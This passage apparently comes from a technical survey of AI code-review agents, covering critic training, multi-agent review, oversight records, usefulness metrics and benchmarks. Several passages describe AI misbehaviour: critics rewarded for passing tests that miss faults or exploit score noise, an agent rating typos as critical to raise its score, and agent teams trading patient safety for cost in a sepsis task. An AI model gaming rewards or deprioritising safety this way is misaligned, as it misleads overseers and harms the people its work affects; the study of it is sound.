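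### Training critics on the revision

OpenAI trained CriticGPT on human ratings, which could reward a critique that sounded convincing but did not help anyone repair the code. Xie and colleagues instead rewarded their critic when the coding model's revision passed all the tests. The critic received the problem and the current code, but no test results.

Training had two stages. The critic first learned from critiques that a model had written with the help of test results. It then wrote several critiques of the same program, and the coding model revised the program once for each. Each critique's score was:

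(reward − average reward for the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The reward was 1 if the revision passed and 0 if it failed, so training favoured critiques that worked better than others for the same program. If all the revisions of a program passed, or none did, the critic learned nothing from that program.

The first stage mainly made the critic better at judging whether code was correct and did little to improve the revisions. After that stage, one round of review repaired 3.5% of the hard-problem programs but broke 3.0%. After the second stage, it repaired 4.7% and broke 0.9%. The critic also helped a stronger coding model, raising GPT-4o's score from 20.6% to 25.5% over five rounds.

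This kind of reward has several weaknesses:

- **Gaps in the tests.** The critic gets full credit for a revision that passes the tests but is wrong in a way they don't cover. It also has little reason to consider other qualities. On a second benchmark, programs revised with Xie and colleagues' critic ran out of time in 16.6% of cases, up from 10.5% without a critic.
- **Abandoned correct answers.** *ReCrit* (2026) points out that a reward based only on the final answer treats a model that gave up a correct answer in the same way as one that never found it. ReCrit trains the model that receives the criticism and scores these outcomes separately.
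- **Noise and empty form.** Zhang and colleagues reward SCOPE's critic for the improvement over the first draft and for a clear, well-structured critique. They warn that a critic trained only on improvement may exploit noise in the test scores, while one trained only on form may write plausible critiques that do not help.

Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that training the critic is not always the main source of improvement. On 175 tasks, the coding model solved 36 alone, 64 with an untrained critic and 69 with the trained one.

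Some critic models are trained to judge work instead. *SWE-Critix* (2026) rewards a model for correctly predicting whether a coding agent's work will pass the tests. That could improve a rule for when the agent should stop, but it does not teach the model to explain a fault. For mathematical solutions, *RefCritic* (2025) rewards both correct judgements and successful revisions.

### Mutual review in teams of agents

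Having agents review each other's work may not make the finished product safer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The test data made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

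Single agents usually put more weight on catching sepsis cases than teams do. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues then required each coder to get approval from an assigned reviewer, either another coder or the manager. They also told reviewers to check the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

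In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and one coder became responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to edit any file.

Agents in teams seem to have done worse mainly because they took less responsibility for the work. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice missed cases or try to fix them. These three differences accounted statistically for 84% of the single agents' advantage, but the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so this does not prove cause. In a second task, recommending news while avoiding misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant.

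The researchers also tested consulting proposals, where there was no code to run. With Opus 4.1, teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's. Adding an ethics lead with authority over the team raised the scores above the single agent's, according to the language model that graded them.

The shop could have the same problem with refunds. One agent might approve `refund` and another might approve `cancel_item`, even though the two functions together pay customers too much. To prevent this, one agent needs to be responsible for testing the whole refund process and have permission to change either function.

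### Reviewers that share the author's blind spots

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should review agent-written code, with people stepping in when an agent is uncertain or a change is risky. He acknowledges that an author and reviewer from the same model family may miss the same faults. He proposes using several reviewers, potentially built on different models, and approving a change only if they all agree.

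How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether it misses different bugs from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of bugs. If their misses are independent, 4% of bugs get past both. If they miss exactly the same bugs, 20% still get through.

Some evidence suggests that different models look for different things. In *UserSWE* (2026), reviewing models checked another model's judgements of coding agents' conversations with simulated users. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of the judgements it reviewed, and 70.3% of its objections concerned evidence. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25.4%, and its objections were split almost evenly between evidence and guidance. Neither these results nor OpenAI's address rates for comments on Codex's own code show how many errors both models would miss.

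Even very different models will make the same mistake if they lack the same fact. Running the code is often a more independent check than asking another model. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, found that a reviewer model's size did not consistently predict how well it judged coding agents' patches. Weaker reviewers could do well when they had decisive evidence, such as official test results. Structured evidence that had not been checked led reviewers to catch more defects but also to reject more correct patches.

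### What the supervising person needs to see

If agents settle most comments between themselves, a person does not need to read every exchange. But the final diff does not show which comments the agent rejected, which questions remain open or what nobody tested. Guo and colleagues note that long records and confident summaries often hide omissions, so a summary by the coding agent is not enough either. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) proposes turning evidence from the agent's working process into review questions with links to their sources.

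Alenezi recommends that every automated resolution come with a "receipt" recording the version of the code, the checks behind the decision and what those checks depended on. If a later change affects any of these, the system should reopen the comment, because one round of a loop can undo a repair made in an earlier round. In Alenezi's tests on synthetic code histories, a system that stopped checking a problem after its first successful repair caught none of the cases where the problem came back.

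For the refund pull request, a useful record could be short:

After reading review comments on a store's refund code, an AI agent might report that it fixed a bug that let refunds exceed the order total, and that a test checks the fix by trying two 80-dollar refunds on a 100-dollar order. It might reject a comment about an empty payment number because the database requires one. It might also ask whether the shop should email customers about refunds, and note that no test covers what happens if the payment succeeds but saving the record fails.

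The person can answer the email question in seconds, and the last line points to the bug the reviewer missed. An agent could write that line without first recognising the bug, by listing the steps that can fail and checking which ones the tests cover.

A supervisor who steps in only when agents disagree or report uncertainty would miss any fault that no agent noticed. The supervisor should therefore also read a random sample of the changes that agents approved without dispute. Monperrus warns that people tend to approve agent-written code because it looks right and the tests pass, so the sample has to be small enough for the supervisor to examine each change properly.

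## Measuring usefulness by what happens after a comment

A company that runs a review agent has a record of whether anyone reacted to each comment, closed the thread or edited the code. With more work, the company can find out whether the problem went away, whether the code failed later and whether the comment saved anyone time. Most published figures cover reactions, closed threads and code edits, because the review tool records these automatically.

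### Reactions and closed threads

A reaction, such as a thumbs up, gives the reader's own opinion of a comment, but most readers never leave one. Vijayvergiya and colleagues received explicit feedback on about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in code review and on only 2% of those it showed in developers' code editors. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 45% of respondents said that authors did not engage with AI comments at least half the time. But silence is hard to interpret, because an author who fixes a problem without replying leaves the same record as one who never read the comment.

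The resolution rate covers every comment, because every thread is either open or closed. However, an author can close a thread with one click without fixing anything. If a project requires authors to close every thread before merging, its rate will approach 100% regardless of how useful the comments are. Copilot can now also close threads automatically, and Alenezi points out that GitHub has not published the criteria. A resolution rate that includes those threads partly reflects Copilot's own assessment of whether the author addressed its comments.

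### Changes to the code

The address rate counts only comments followed by a code change that responds to them, so someone has to decide which changes are responses. The nearby-change signal from the Microsoft study counts any edit within one line of a comment as a response. Google's researchers instead looked for comments that AutoCommenter made on one version of a file but no longer made on a later version. Because an unrelated edit can also make a comment disappear, they inspected 40 such pairs of versions by hand. From this they estimated that developers resolved about 40% of the comments, a rough figure given the small sample.

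A single edit can also count several times. Asada and colleagues traced the comments that Kleene based on extracted rules and found that 190 had a recorded code change. Of those comments, 58 were on the same line as another comment that also had one. Kleene made some of the recorded changes itself, in an automatic mode that repairs the code and records the result without a developer's decision.

### Published rates and their denominators

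Companies report very different rates, partly because they calculate them from different quantities. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at the appliance maker Beko accepted and implemented 73.8% of a review bot's comments. *iCodeReviewer* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a security reviewer that ran for a week on two of Huawei's production lines. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) evaluates the reviewer that the makers of the coding agent OpenHands use on their own code.

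| Tool | Counted as a success | Divided by | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCodeReviewer, first line | Comments that developers accepted | Its comments in one week | 84% (C/C++), 71% (Java) | Peng and colleagues |
| iCodeReviewer, second line | Same | Same | "still low" | Peng and colleagues |
| Beko's bot | Comments that developers accepted and implemented | The bot's comments | 73.8% | *Automated Code Review In Practice* |
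| Uber's uReview | Comments that code authors addressed | All its comments | about 65% | Roy Choudhary and colleagues |
| Google's AutoCommenter | Comments resolved by a code change, partly checked by hand | Its comments | about 40% | Vijayvergiya and colleagues |
| Meta's patches | Patches that authors applied | Patches shown | 28.7% | Maddila and colleagues |
| Meta's patches | Patches that authors applied | Human comments that called for a code change | 19.7% | Maddila and colleagues |
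| CodeRabbit's GitHub action | Comments addressed at least in part | 713 English comments on merged pull requests | 19.2% (about 137) | Sun and colleagues |
| code-review-gpt | Same | 773 such comments | 0.9% (about 7) | Sun and colleagues |
| OpenHands' reviewer | Suggestions that a language model finds in the merged code | Its suggestions | close to the human rate | Wang and Smith |

The two rows for Meta describe the same patches from the same model, but the lower rate also counts comments for which Meta had no patch good enough to show.

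iCodeReviewer's results varied with the code it reviewed. On the first production line, the improvements that Peng and colleagues report imply that the previous tool's acceptance rates were about 49% for C/C++ and 39% for Java. On the second line, iCodeReviewer raised acceptance by about 37% relative to the old tool, but the rate was still low. Peng and colleagues suggest that the software there was more complicated and specialised. A team that expected 84% because of the paper's summary, which says "up to 84%", might be disappointed.

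Acceptance also differs from outsiders' judgments of quality. Three experienced engineers classified 40% of iCodeReviewer's comments on a set of test programs as misleading. The test programs were not the code from the trial week, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a buyer would get very different impressions from them.

OpenHands' measure favours quiet reviewers because Wang and Smith score a pull request with no suggestions as perfect, even when the code contains a bug. Suppose the bot comments on five of ten pull requests, and authors take up 40% of its suggestions on those five. Its average score per pull request is 70%. If it then stays silent on eight of the ten, the score rises to 88% even though its suggestions are no better.

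### Where the range from 0.9% to 19.2% comes from

Chowdhury and colleagues write that developers addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of review agents' comments, compared with 60% of human reviewers' comments. The figures come from Sun and colleagues, who studied add-ons from before 2025. The lowest and highest rates each belong to a single tool, code-review-gpt and CodeRabbit's action, so the range does not describe review agents in general.

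Much of the gap comes from comments on files that nobody changed between the comment and the merge, because these all count as unaddressed. They make up 97% of code-review-gpt's comments and 53% of CodeRabbit's, but only 8% of human ones. The 150 comments that Sun and colleagues labelled by hand were all on files that did change later. In that sample, code authors addressed 26% of comments from tools that review whole files, 36% of comments from tools that comment on blocks of code, and 80% of human comments. Across all comments, including those on unchanged files, the rates were about 3%, 17% and 60%.

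A company can report very different figures for the same agent, all of them accurate. Suppose the agent posts 100 comments. Ten get a reaction, and eight of those are positive. Authors close 70 of the threads. They later edit the files under 60 of the comments, and those edits address 30 of the comments and fully fix a real problem in 20 cases. The company could report 80% positive reactions, 70% resolved, 50% addressed among comments on files that changed, 30% addressed overall or 20% that led to a full fix.

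Real differences between tools and readers add to this spread. OpenAI's 53% rate on human-written pull requests, for example, involved a much stronger model than those Sun and colleagues studied, and the readers were OpenAI's own staff. Published rates are therefore most useful for tracking one tool in one company over time, as long as the company keeps the same definition.

### Following a problem through later revisions

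None of these rates shows that a problem is gone. Alenezi tested this with problems whose true state was always known. He wrote 12 kinds of small Python program, each with a fault, a review comment about it and six or seven hidden tests that define a full repair. Scripts then applied different sequences of edits, such as reformatting followed by a partial fix, which produced 441 problems and 1,284 later states of the code to judge.

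One of the programs, `parse_quantity`, is the quantity check from the earlier example, where the reviewer noticed that it accepts −3. The table compares three ways to decide whether the problem is fixed.

| Revision | What the author does | Really fixed? | Commented line has changed | Test of −3 passes | Tests of −3, 0 and 7 pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reformats the code | no | yes | no | no |
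| 2 | Rejects negative numbers but not zero | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | Moves the check to a helper function and gets it right | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | Edits the helper so that it accepts zero again | no | yes | yes | no |

A rule that counts a comment as resolved when the line changes is wrong three times out of four. Checking only the reviewer's own example gives the wrong result twice, because the example covers only part of the problem. The test of 7 is meant to catch a "repair" that also rejects valid quantities.

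Across all the histories, the changed-line rule marked a problem as resolved in 460 of the 631 states where it was still present, or 72.9%. Copilot's resolution rate in the study by Cynthia and colleagues is also 72.9%, but the two figures measure unrelated things. In 41 other states, the rule marked a problem as unresolved when the author had fixed it by adding lines around the commented one.

The 72.9% error rate depends heavily on which edits Alenezi put into the scripts. In 194 of the 631 states, the only edits were cosmetic, and the rule gets all of these wrong by design. Without them, its error rate would be 61%. Because the data are constructed, we can't use them to estimate how often threads on GitHub close while the code is still unrepaired. They show which kinds of edit the rule gets wrong, and Alenezi has published a plan for measuring how common these edits are in real pull requests.

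His alternative is the "receipt", which ties each verdict to one revision of the code. The receipt includes the text of every function and setting the tests used, and the system reruns the tests only when that text changes. At revision 4 of `parse_quantity`, the helper's text no longer matches the receipt, so the system reruns the tests and finds that the code accepts zero.

With three tests per problem, this method wrongly declared 11% of the remaining problems fixed. The error rate was 37% with only the reviewer's example and 2.6% with five tests. Better tests reduced errors more than rerunning them did, but rerunning also helped. When the system stopped checking after the first pass, the error rate with three tests was 30%.

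Those tests came from the hidden set, which a real team would not have. In a second experiment, one AI agent wrote three tests from the review comment and the original code, and another independently wrote a fuller set to judge the result. The error rate was 13%. The fuller set and Alenezi's hidden tests gave different results for 92 of the 1,284 states, mainly because some comments were ambiguous. For example, one comment left it unclear whether a function could change its caller's list.

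A comment therefore has to be specific before anyone can measure whether it led to a repair. A developer could turn the exact comment on the refund pull request into a test that refunds 80 dollars twice, but nobody could write a test for the vague comment's "may not cover all cases". Comments about readability or design usually have no test either, so people have to judge those repairs.

### How nitpicks raise the address rate

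An agent can get a high address rate by commenting only on problems that authors find easy to fix. Suppose a month's changes contain 10 serious bugs, 30 ordinary bugs and 100 spelling mistakes. As in the earlier posting-rule examples, fixing a serious bug saves 600 minutes, an ordinary bug 60 and a spelling mistake 2. One reviewer comments only on bugs, and another comments only on spelling mistakes.

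| Result | Bug reviewer | Spelling reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 28 (8 serious, 20 ordinary) | 100 |
| Comments addressed | 16 (6 serious, 10 ordinary) | 95 |
| Address rate | 57% | 95% |
| Address rate weighted by minutes | 70% | 95% |
| Minutes saved | 4,200 | 190 |
| Share of all 8,000 avoidable minutes | 52.5% | 2.4% |
| Bugs not reported | 12 | 40 |

Weighting the address rate by severity does not solve the problem, because the spelling reviewer's comments all have the same weight and its rate stays at 95%. The ranking reverses only when the company adds up the benefit of the addressed comments, or divides that total by the benefit of fixing every issue in the code. Someone other than the agent should rate severity, because the agent could raise its own score by rating every typo as critical.

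Missed problems are harder to count, because nobody knows about most of them. To estimate their number, a company can have experts closely review a random sample of changes, including some on which the agent posted nothing. OpenHands reports what it calls recall, but this is the bot's share of the suggestions that authors took up, so a bug that neither the bot nor a person noticed doesn't lower it. The bot also usually comments first, so it gets credit for obvious problems that a person would have reported later.

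A company's review comments can drift towards nitpicks even if no one cheats. If the company keeps removing the kinds of comment that authors act on least, it may remove comments about hard design problems along with the useless ones. When the author is a coding agent that obeys every comment, the address rate is uninformative, because even false alarms lead to code changes.

### Later defects

If review prevents bugs, fewer should appear after the merge. The easiest sign of bugs to count is a revert, where developers undo a change. He et al. saw no rise in reverts at the company they studied, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions from this. The share of reverted changes can stay low because the total number of changes has grown. Developers also fix many bugs with a new change instead of a revert, and code can become harder to maintain without any reverts.

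*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) tracks how often changes are reverted or cause production incidents, which are failures that affect the running service. Meta's RADAR system picks out low-risk changes, checks them with a language model and other tools, and merges those that qualify. The merged changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth of the incident rate. This is good evidence that RADAR's choices were safe. It doesn't show that automated review catches more bugs than human review, because the changes were low-risk to begin with and would rarely have failed even if the reviewer had never read the code.

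Many defects also take too long to appear. The code in the refund pull request still sends the money before it saves the record, but this causes harm only when the save fails, which might not happen for a year. By then, few people would connect the missing record to a review in which five comments were about other things.

### Time saved

Companies often measure how long a pull request stays open. At Beko, the average rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the bot was introduced, although one project's average fell from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes. OpenHands' mean time to merge fell by 58% after it introduced its reviewer. Both are before-and-after comparisons, so changes in staff, workload or pull request size could explain part of the difference.

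*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) instead compares pull requests with and without a Copilot review. At any given moment, an open pull request by a person was about 4% more likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed it, while one by a bot was about 21% less likely. Pull requests that Copilot reviews may differ from others in size, urgency or project, so the reviews may not have caused either result.

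Time spent waiting is also different from time spent working. Maddila and colleagues separate the two at Meta with three measures: the time a change waits for or undergoes review, the time reviewers actively look at it, and the total time from publication to closing. When Meta first showed reviewers AI-written patches, time waiting for or undergoing review rose by 5.5% and active reviewing time rose by 6.7%. The total rose by 3.0%, which was not statistically significant, so a company that tracked only the total could have missed the extra work.

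A slower review isn't always worse. He et al. found that pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. These pull requests also received more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision, which the researchers interpret as reviewers engaging more closely with the code.

### Liking AI review and keeping up with the work

Developers can like a tool that doesn't relieve their main difficulty. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most chosen because they reviewed a lot of code, and then surveyed a random sample of the company's reviewers. Among those who answered questions about using AI for review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made it worse. 68% said it had made reviewing faster and 11% said it had made it slower.

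The researchers then tested whether people who used AI review, or saw more of its comments, found it easier to handle the number of pull requests. They measured whether and how often respondents had used AI for review, and whether and how often they had seen AI comments. None of these four measures was associated with less difficulty, and people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty.

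This could mean that AI review adds work, or that overworked people turn to it. One interviewee had built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. Suppose people who use AI have 12 hours of reviewing a week and the tool saves them 2, while people who don't use it have 10 hours. Both groups would spend 10 hours and report the same difficulty, so the survey would show no benefit from a tool that saves 2 hours a week.

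Asking more people would not fix this, and adjusting for workload would fix it only if the researchers could measure the workload each person would have had without AI. There were also few people to compare with, since 93% of respondents had seen a review bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing and 82% had used AI for review themselves. About 9% of the invited developers answered, and those with strong feelings about AI or too little time may have answered at different rates from the rest.

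### A field experiment on review comments

A randomised experiment would remove this difficulty, because chance would decide who saw the comments. It could work like this:

1. The agent reviews every pull request and stores its comments.
2. A random draw decides whether the author and the human reviewers see them. It applies to whole pull requests, because each comment affects how people read the others.
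3. Experts rate whether each stored comment is correct and how severe the problem is, without knowing whether anyone saw it or acted on it.
4. The review tool records how long authors and reviewers actively work on the pull request.
5. At the merge, tests or experts check whether each problem is still in the code.
6. The company counts reverts, incidents and bug fixes in both groups over the following months.

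The hidden comments make it possible to measure how many problems authors would fix without seeing a comment, which an address rate leaves out. Suppose authors who see the comments fix 55% of the real problems, while authors who don't see them fix 30% anyway, with help from colleagues and tests. The agent's address rate would be about 55%, but its comments would have caused only 25 percentage points of that. Severity ratings would show whether those extra repairs were bugs or spelling mistakes, and the time records would show how long they took.

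Measuring the agent's effect on later defects takes a very large trial because these defects are rare. If 2% of pull requests normally cause a defect and the agent prevents a quarter of these, the trial needs about 10,800 pull requests in each group, by a standard calculation with 80% power at the 5% significance level. A large company might merge that many in days. A team that merges 50 a week would need about eight years, so it would do better to count the problems that remain when pull requests are merged.

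A company also can't ethically release a serious security flaw knowingly for the sake of an experiment. It could exclude the most severe findings from the draw, but those are the ones whose effect matters most. It could instead hold back all the comments until the human review is over and show them just before the merge. The company would then learn what people catch on their own without releasing the flaws, but it could no longer compare later defects.

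Experiments outside a workplace avoid this problem but lose some realism. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports an experiment in which developers judged AI advice on code they did not own and faced no consequences for wrong decisions. They might have checked the advice more carefully on their own project.

Meta's two trials of AI-written patches come closest to the full design because they compared randomly assigned groups during real work. Each ran for about a month in late 2024. But Meta withheld only the patches, so both groups still saw the human comments, and it did not measure later defects. The trials therefore don't show whether an AI reviewer's comments are worth reading.

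*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial whose method of measuring time could be used for review comments. The researchers randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each of their real tasks, and labelled screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. They found that AI slowed the developers by about 20%. The tools are long out of date, and the tasks were programming, not review. But labelling recordings in a trial of review comments would separate the time code authors spend checking false alarms from the time they spend fixing bugs.

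## Testing reviewers before they are deployed

A field trial exposes developers to a reviewer's mistakes, so a company choosing a review agent would rather know beforehand which ones find bugs and which waste time. Benchmarks test this by running each reviewer on a fixed set of old code changes and scoring its comments. Early benchmarks scored how closely the wording matched a human reviewer's. Newer ones check whether a comment identifies a known bug, or whether it leads to better code.

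### Comparing words with a human comment

The usual measure of wording is BLEU, which researchers borrowed from machine translation. It takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the generated comment and finds the share of each that also occurs in the human comment. With equal weights, the formula in *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) comes to:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

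Here p₁ is the share of matching single words, p₂ is the share of matching word pairs, and so on. The brevity penalty lowers the score of a comment shorter than the human one.

Suppose a human reviewer of the refund pull request wrote, "The function does not check for earlier refunds." Two agents then comment on the same code:

- "Staff could pay back 80 dollars twice on a 100-dollar order."
- "The function does not check for negative refunds."

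The 80-dollar comment describes the same bug as the human comment but scores 0 because the two have no words in common. The comment about negative refunds is false, because line 13 rejects negative amounts, but it scores about 0.71, based on its four shares of 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5.

BLEU, which scores a tool's comment by its word overlap with a human reviewer's, can rate real comments too low or too high. *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) gives an example in which a human reviewer wrote "We don't need super here" and a tool wrote "Unnecessary call to super". People rated the tool's comment excellent, but its BLEU score was low. Another tool wrote "stringbuilder?" where the human had written "swallow?". People considered that comment poor, but BLEU overrated it.

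Researchers knew early on that BLEU alone was a weak test of review comments. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) used it but added human ratings, because review comments are "diverse and non-unique". According to the survey *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), published systems scored only 1% to 12% on BLEU, while people who read the generated comments judged about half of them valid.

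The human comment may also be a poor example to copy. In *CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2024), two raters gave comments from a widely used collection a relevance score out of five. The human comments averaged 2.13, and those by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old, averaged 2.90. Training GPT-3.5 to match the human comments perfectly would therefore have made its comments less relevant by this measure.

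Comparing the meanings of comments instead of their words helps only partly. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* describes a case where a human and OpenAI's Codex both warned that a program read from a list before checking what it contained. Codex's comment scored 0 out of 100 on BLEU, which compares words, and about 55 on a measure that compares numerical representations of the two texts. A score of 55 is hard to interpret when both comments are about the same fault.

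### Old bugs as review tasks

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, avoid the comparison with human comments by starting from bugs that somebody later fixed. The bugs come from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects. Each becomes a review task as follows:

1. A language model reads the bug report and the fix, and discards the bug if careful review could not have prevented it.
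2. A program finds the earlier commits that last changed the faulty lines, and the pull requests those commits came from. It keeps the bug only if there is exactly one such pull request.
3. The model writes a short description of the bug and labels its severity.
4. The reviewer under test receives the old pull request, without the description or the fix.

In one task, a function that turns web addresses into links cut the original address to the length of its decoded copy. The original could be longer, which left stray characters outside the link. A reviewer passes this task if any of its comments identifies that fault.

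The process reduced 2,294 bugs to 584. The published results cover 174 of these, which people had already validated for SWE-bench. All of them got past whatever review the project did at the time, so they are probably harder to find than the average bug. They are also more natural than the bugs OpenAI's contractors inserted to train CriticGPT.

The tracing step can go wrong, because the last pull request to change a line may only have moved or reformatted it. The model that filters the bugs gets the fix but not the pull request that the reviewer will check. Some tasks may therefore be impossible, so even a perfect reviewer might score below 100%.

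A second model acts as judge and sorts every comment into one of three groups: it identifies the known bug, it makes some other valid point, or it is noise. Pereira and colleagues calculate two measures from these labels:

known-defect detection rate = tasks in which at least one comment identifies the known bug ÷ all tasks

usefulness rate = (comments that identify the known bug + other valid comments) ÷ all comments

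The study tested four models in two ways. In the simple version, the model reads the diff once and writes its comments. In the other, called Reflexion, the model also criticises and revises its own review. The study also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google whose underlying model is not public. The table shows averages over three judges.

| Reviewer | Known bugs found, one pass | Known bugs found, Reflexion | Useful comments, one pass | Useful comments, Reflexion |
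|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 53.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | not applicable | 78.0% | not applicable |

The best systems found about 33% of the known bugs. They did better on severe ones. GPT-5.2 with Reflexion found 45.8% of the high-severity bugs and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones. Current review agents may find more, because much stronger models have come out since and the four models in this test could not open other files or run the code.

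### When the two measures disagree

A reviewer can have a high usefulness rate and still miss nearly all the important problems. Suppose two reviewers each examine ten changes, each containing one known bug.

| Result | Quiet reviewer | Talkative reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that identify a known bug | 1 | 5 |
| Other valid comments | 8 | 13 |
| Noise | 1 | 12 |
| All comments | 10 | 30 |
| Usefulness rate | 90% | 60% |
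| Known-defect detection rate | 10% | 50% |

The quiet reviewer scores higher on usefulness, but the talkative one scores higher on detection. To choose between them, a team has to estimate the value of catching bugs and of its own time. The earlier estimates assumed that catching an ordinary bug saves 60 minutes, checking each comment takes 5, and each false alarm wastes another 10. With those figures, the quiet reviewer breaks even and the talkative one saves 30 minutes. If checking each comment takes 10 minutes instead, the quiet reviewer loses 50 minutes and the talkative one loses 120. These calculations give the other valid comments no value, which undervalues them if they are good and overvalues them if they are distracting.

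The real results contain a similar reversal. Gemini Code Assist scored higher than GPT-5-mini with Reflexion on usefulness, 78.0% to 72.6%, but found 8.1% of the known bugs, while GPT-5-mini found 33.7%. The detection gap is large under every judge, but the usefulness gap comes almost entirely from one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which rated 58.1% of Gemini's comments useful and 41.7% of GPT-5-mini's. The other two judges scored the reviewers within a percentage point of each other on usefulness.

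### Turning human comments into tests

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* presents c-CRAB, a benchmark that turns each human review comment into a test that a program can run, so the comments' wording doesn't matter. The researchers began with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests. They kept 595 after removing those that raised no specific, checkable problem, such as praise and requests for clarification.

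A model then wrote a test for each remaining comment. The test had to fail on the code as submitted and pass on the code after the author addressed the comment. This worked for 481 comments. Finally, a coding agent (Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6) tried to revise the code using the human comment, without seeing the test. The researchers kept the 234 comments, from 184 pull requests, for which it succeeded.

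One paper scored an automated reviewer by giving its comments to the same coding agent and running the tests on the revised code. If a test passes, the review counts as having raised the human reviewer's concern.

| Reviewer | Comments | Comments per pull request | Tests passed | Tests passed per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 7.3 | 32.1% | 5.6 |
| Devin Review | 1,344 | 7.3 | 24.8% | 4.3 |
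| PR-Agent | 524 | 2.8 | 23.1% | 10.3 |
| Codex | 324 | 1.8 | 20.1% | 14.5 |

All four together passed 41.5% of the tests. The human comments score 100%, but only because the researchers had discarded the others.

Claude Code passed the most tests, but Codex leads by a wide margin when the score accounts for the number of comments. Claude Code's lead also depends on the type of test. Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code and check how it behaves, and Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent tie on those at 38.1%. The rest inspect the code's text or structure, and Claude Code passed 30.7% of them, compared with 16.1% for Codex.

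Tests that check the text of the code can be strict about how the author solves a problem. In one project, a human reviewer objected that a field could hold only 200 characters and asked for a field type with no such limit. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested considering 400 characters. Its comment failed because the test checks for the unlimited type. That seems fair here, since text could also exceed 400 characters. In other cases, the researchers found tests fitted so closely to one solution that they would penalise an equally good alternative.

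A valid comment that no human made earns no credit, because no test exists for it. Suppose the human reviewer of the refund pull request noticed only the excess refund, and an agent instead reported that the payment may go unrecorded, which is arguably a worse bug. The coding agent would fix that bug, but the test for the excess refund would still fail, and the review would score zero.

This probably happens often. The researchers read 92 comments the four tools made on six pull requests and judged 77 (84%) useful. The tools wrote more about robustness and testing than people did, and less about design, documentation and maintainability. The pass rates therefore measure how well a tool can replace a particular human reviewer. A team that wants an additional reviewer may prefer a tool that notices different things.

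A false alarm lowers a reviewer's score in c-CRAB only if it leads the coding agent to break something that a test covers. The published comparison has no run in which the agent revised the code without a review, so the comments may have contributed little to some of the passes. As with SWE-Review, the scores also depend on which agent revises the code.

### Scoring without a human comment

Naik and colleagues' measure, CRScore, needs neither a human comment nor a known bug. A language model lists statements about what the change does and what it implies, and static analysers add any problems they detect. The resulting list serves as a set of topics that a good review might cover. Another model compares each sentence of the review with each topic and counts a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold of about 0.73. CRScore then calculates:

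- conciseness = review sentences that match a topic ÷ all review sentences
- comprehensiveness = topics that a sentence matches ÷ all topics
- relevance = 2 × conciseness × comprehensiveness ÷ (conciseness + comprehensiveness)

If three of a review's four sentences match and together cover two of five topics, the review scores 75% for conciseness, 40% for comprehensiveness and 52% for relevance.

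On 300 code changes, CRScore's relevance score had a rank correlation of 0.54 with human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation for BLEU was almost exactly 0. GPT-4o's direct ratings of the comments did slightly better than CRScore, at 0.605, but GPT-4o was also given the human comment for comparison.

CRScore rewards a review for being on topic, even if what it says is false. The false alarm on the refund pull request could score well because it mentions the payment number and the call that sends the money, both likely topics. Naik and colleagues also found that CRScore tended to overrate comments containing code and underrate short questions such as "Why do we need these imports". Its conciseness score doesn't measure length, since ten sentences that all match a topic score 100%.

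### How far to trust a model judge

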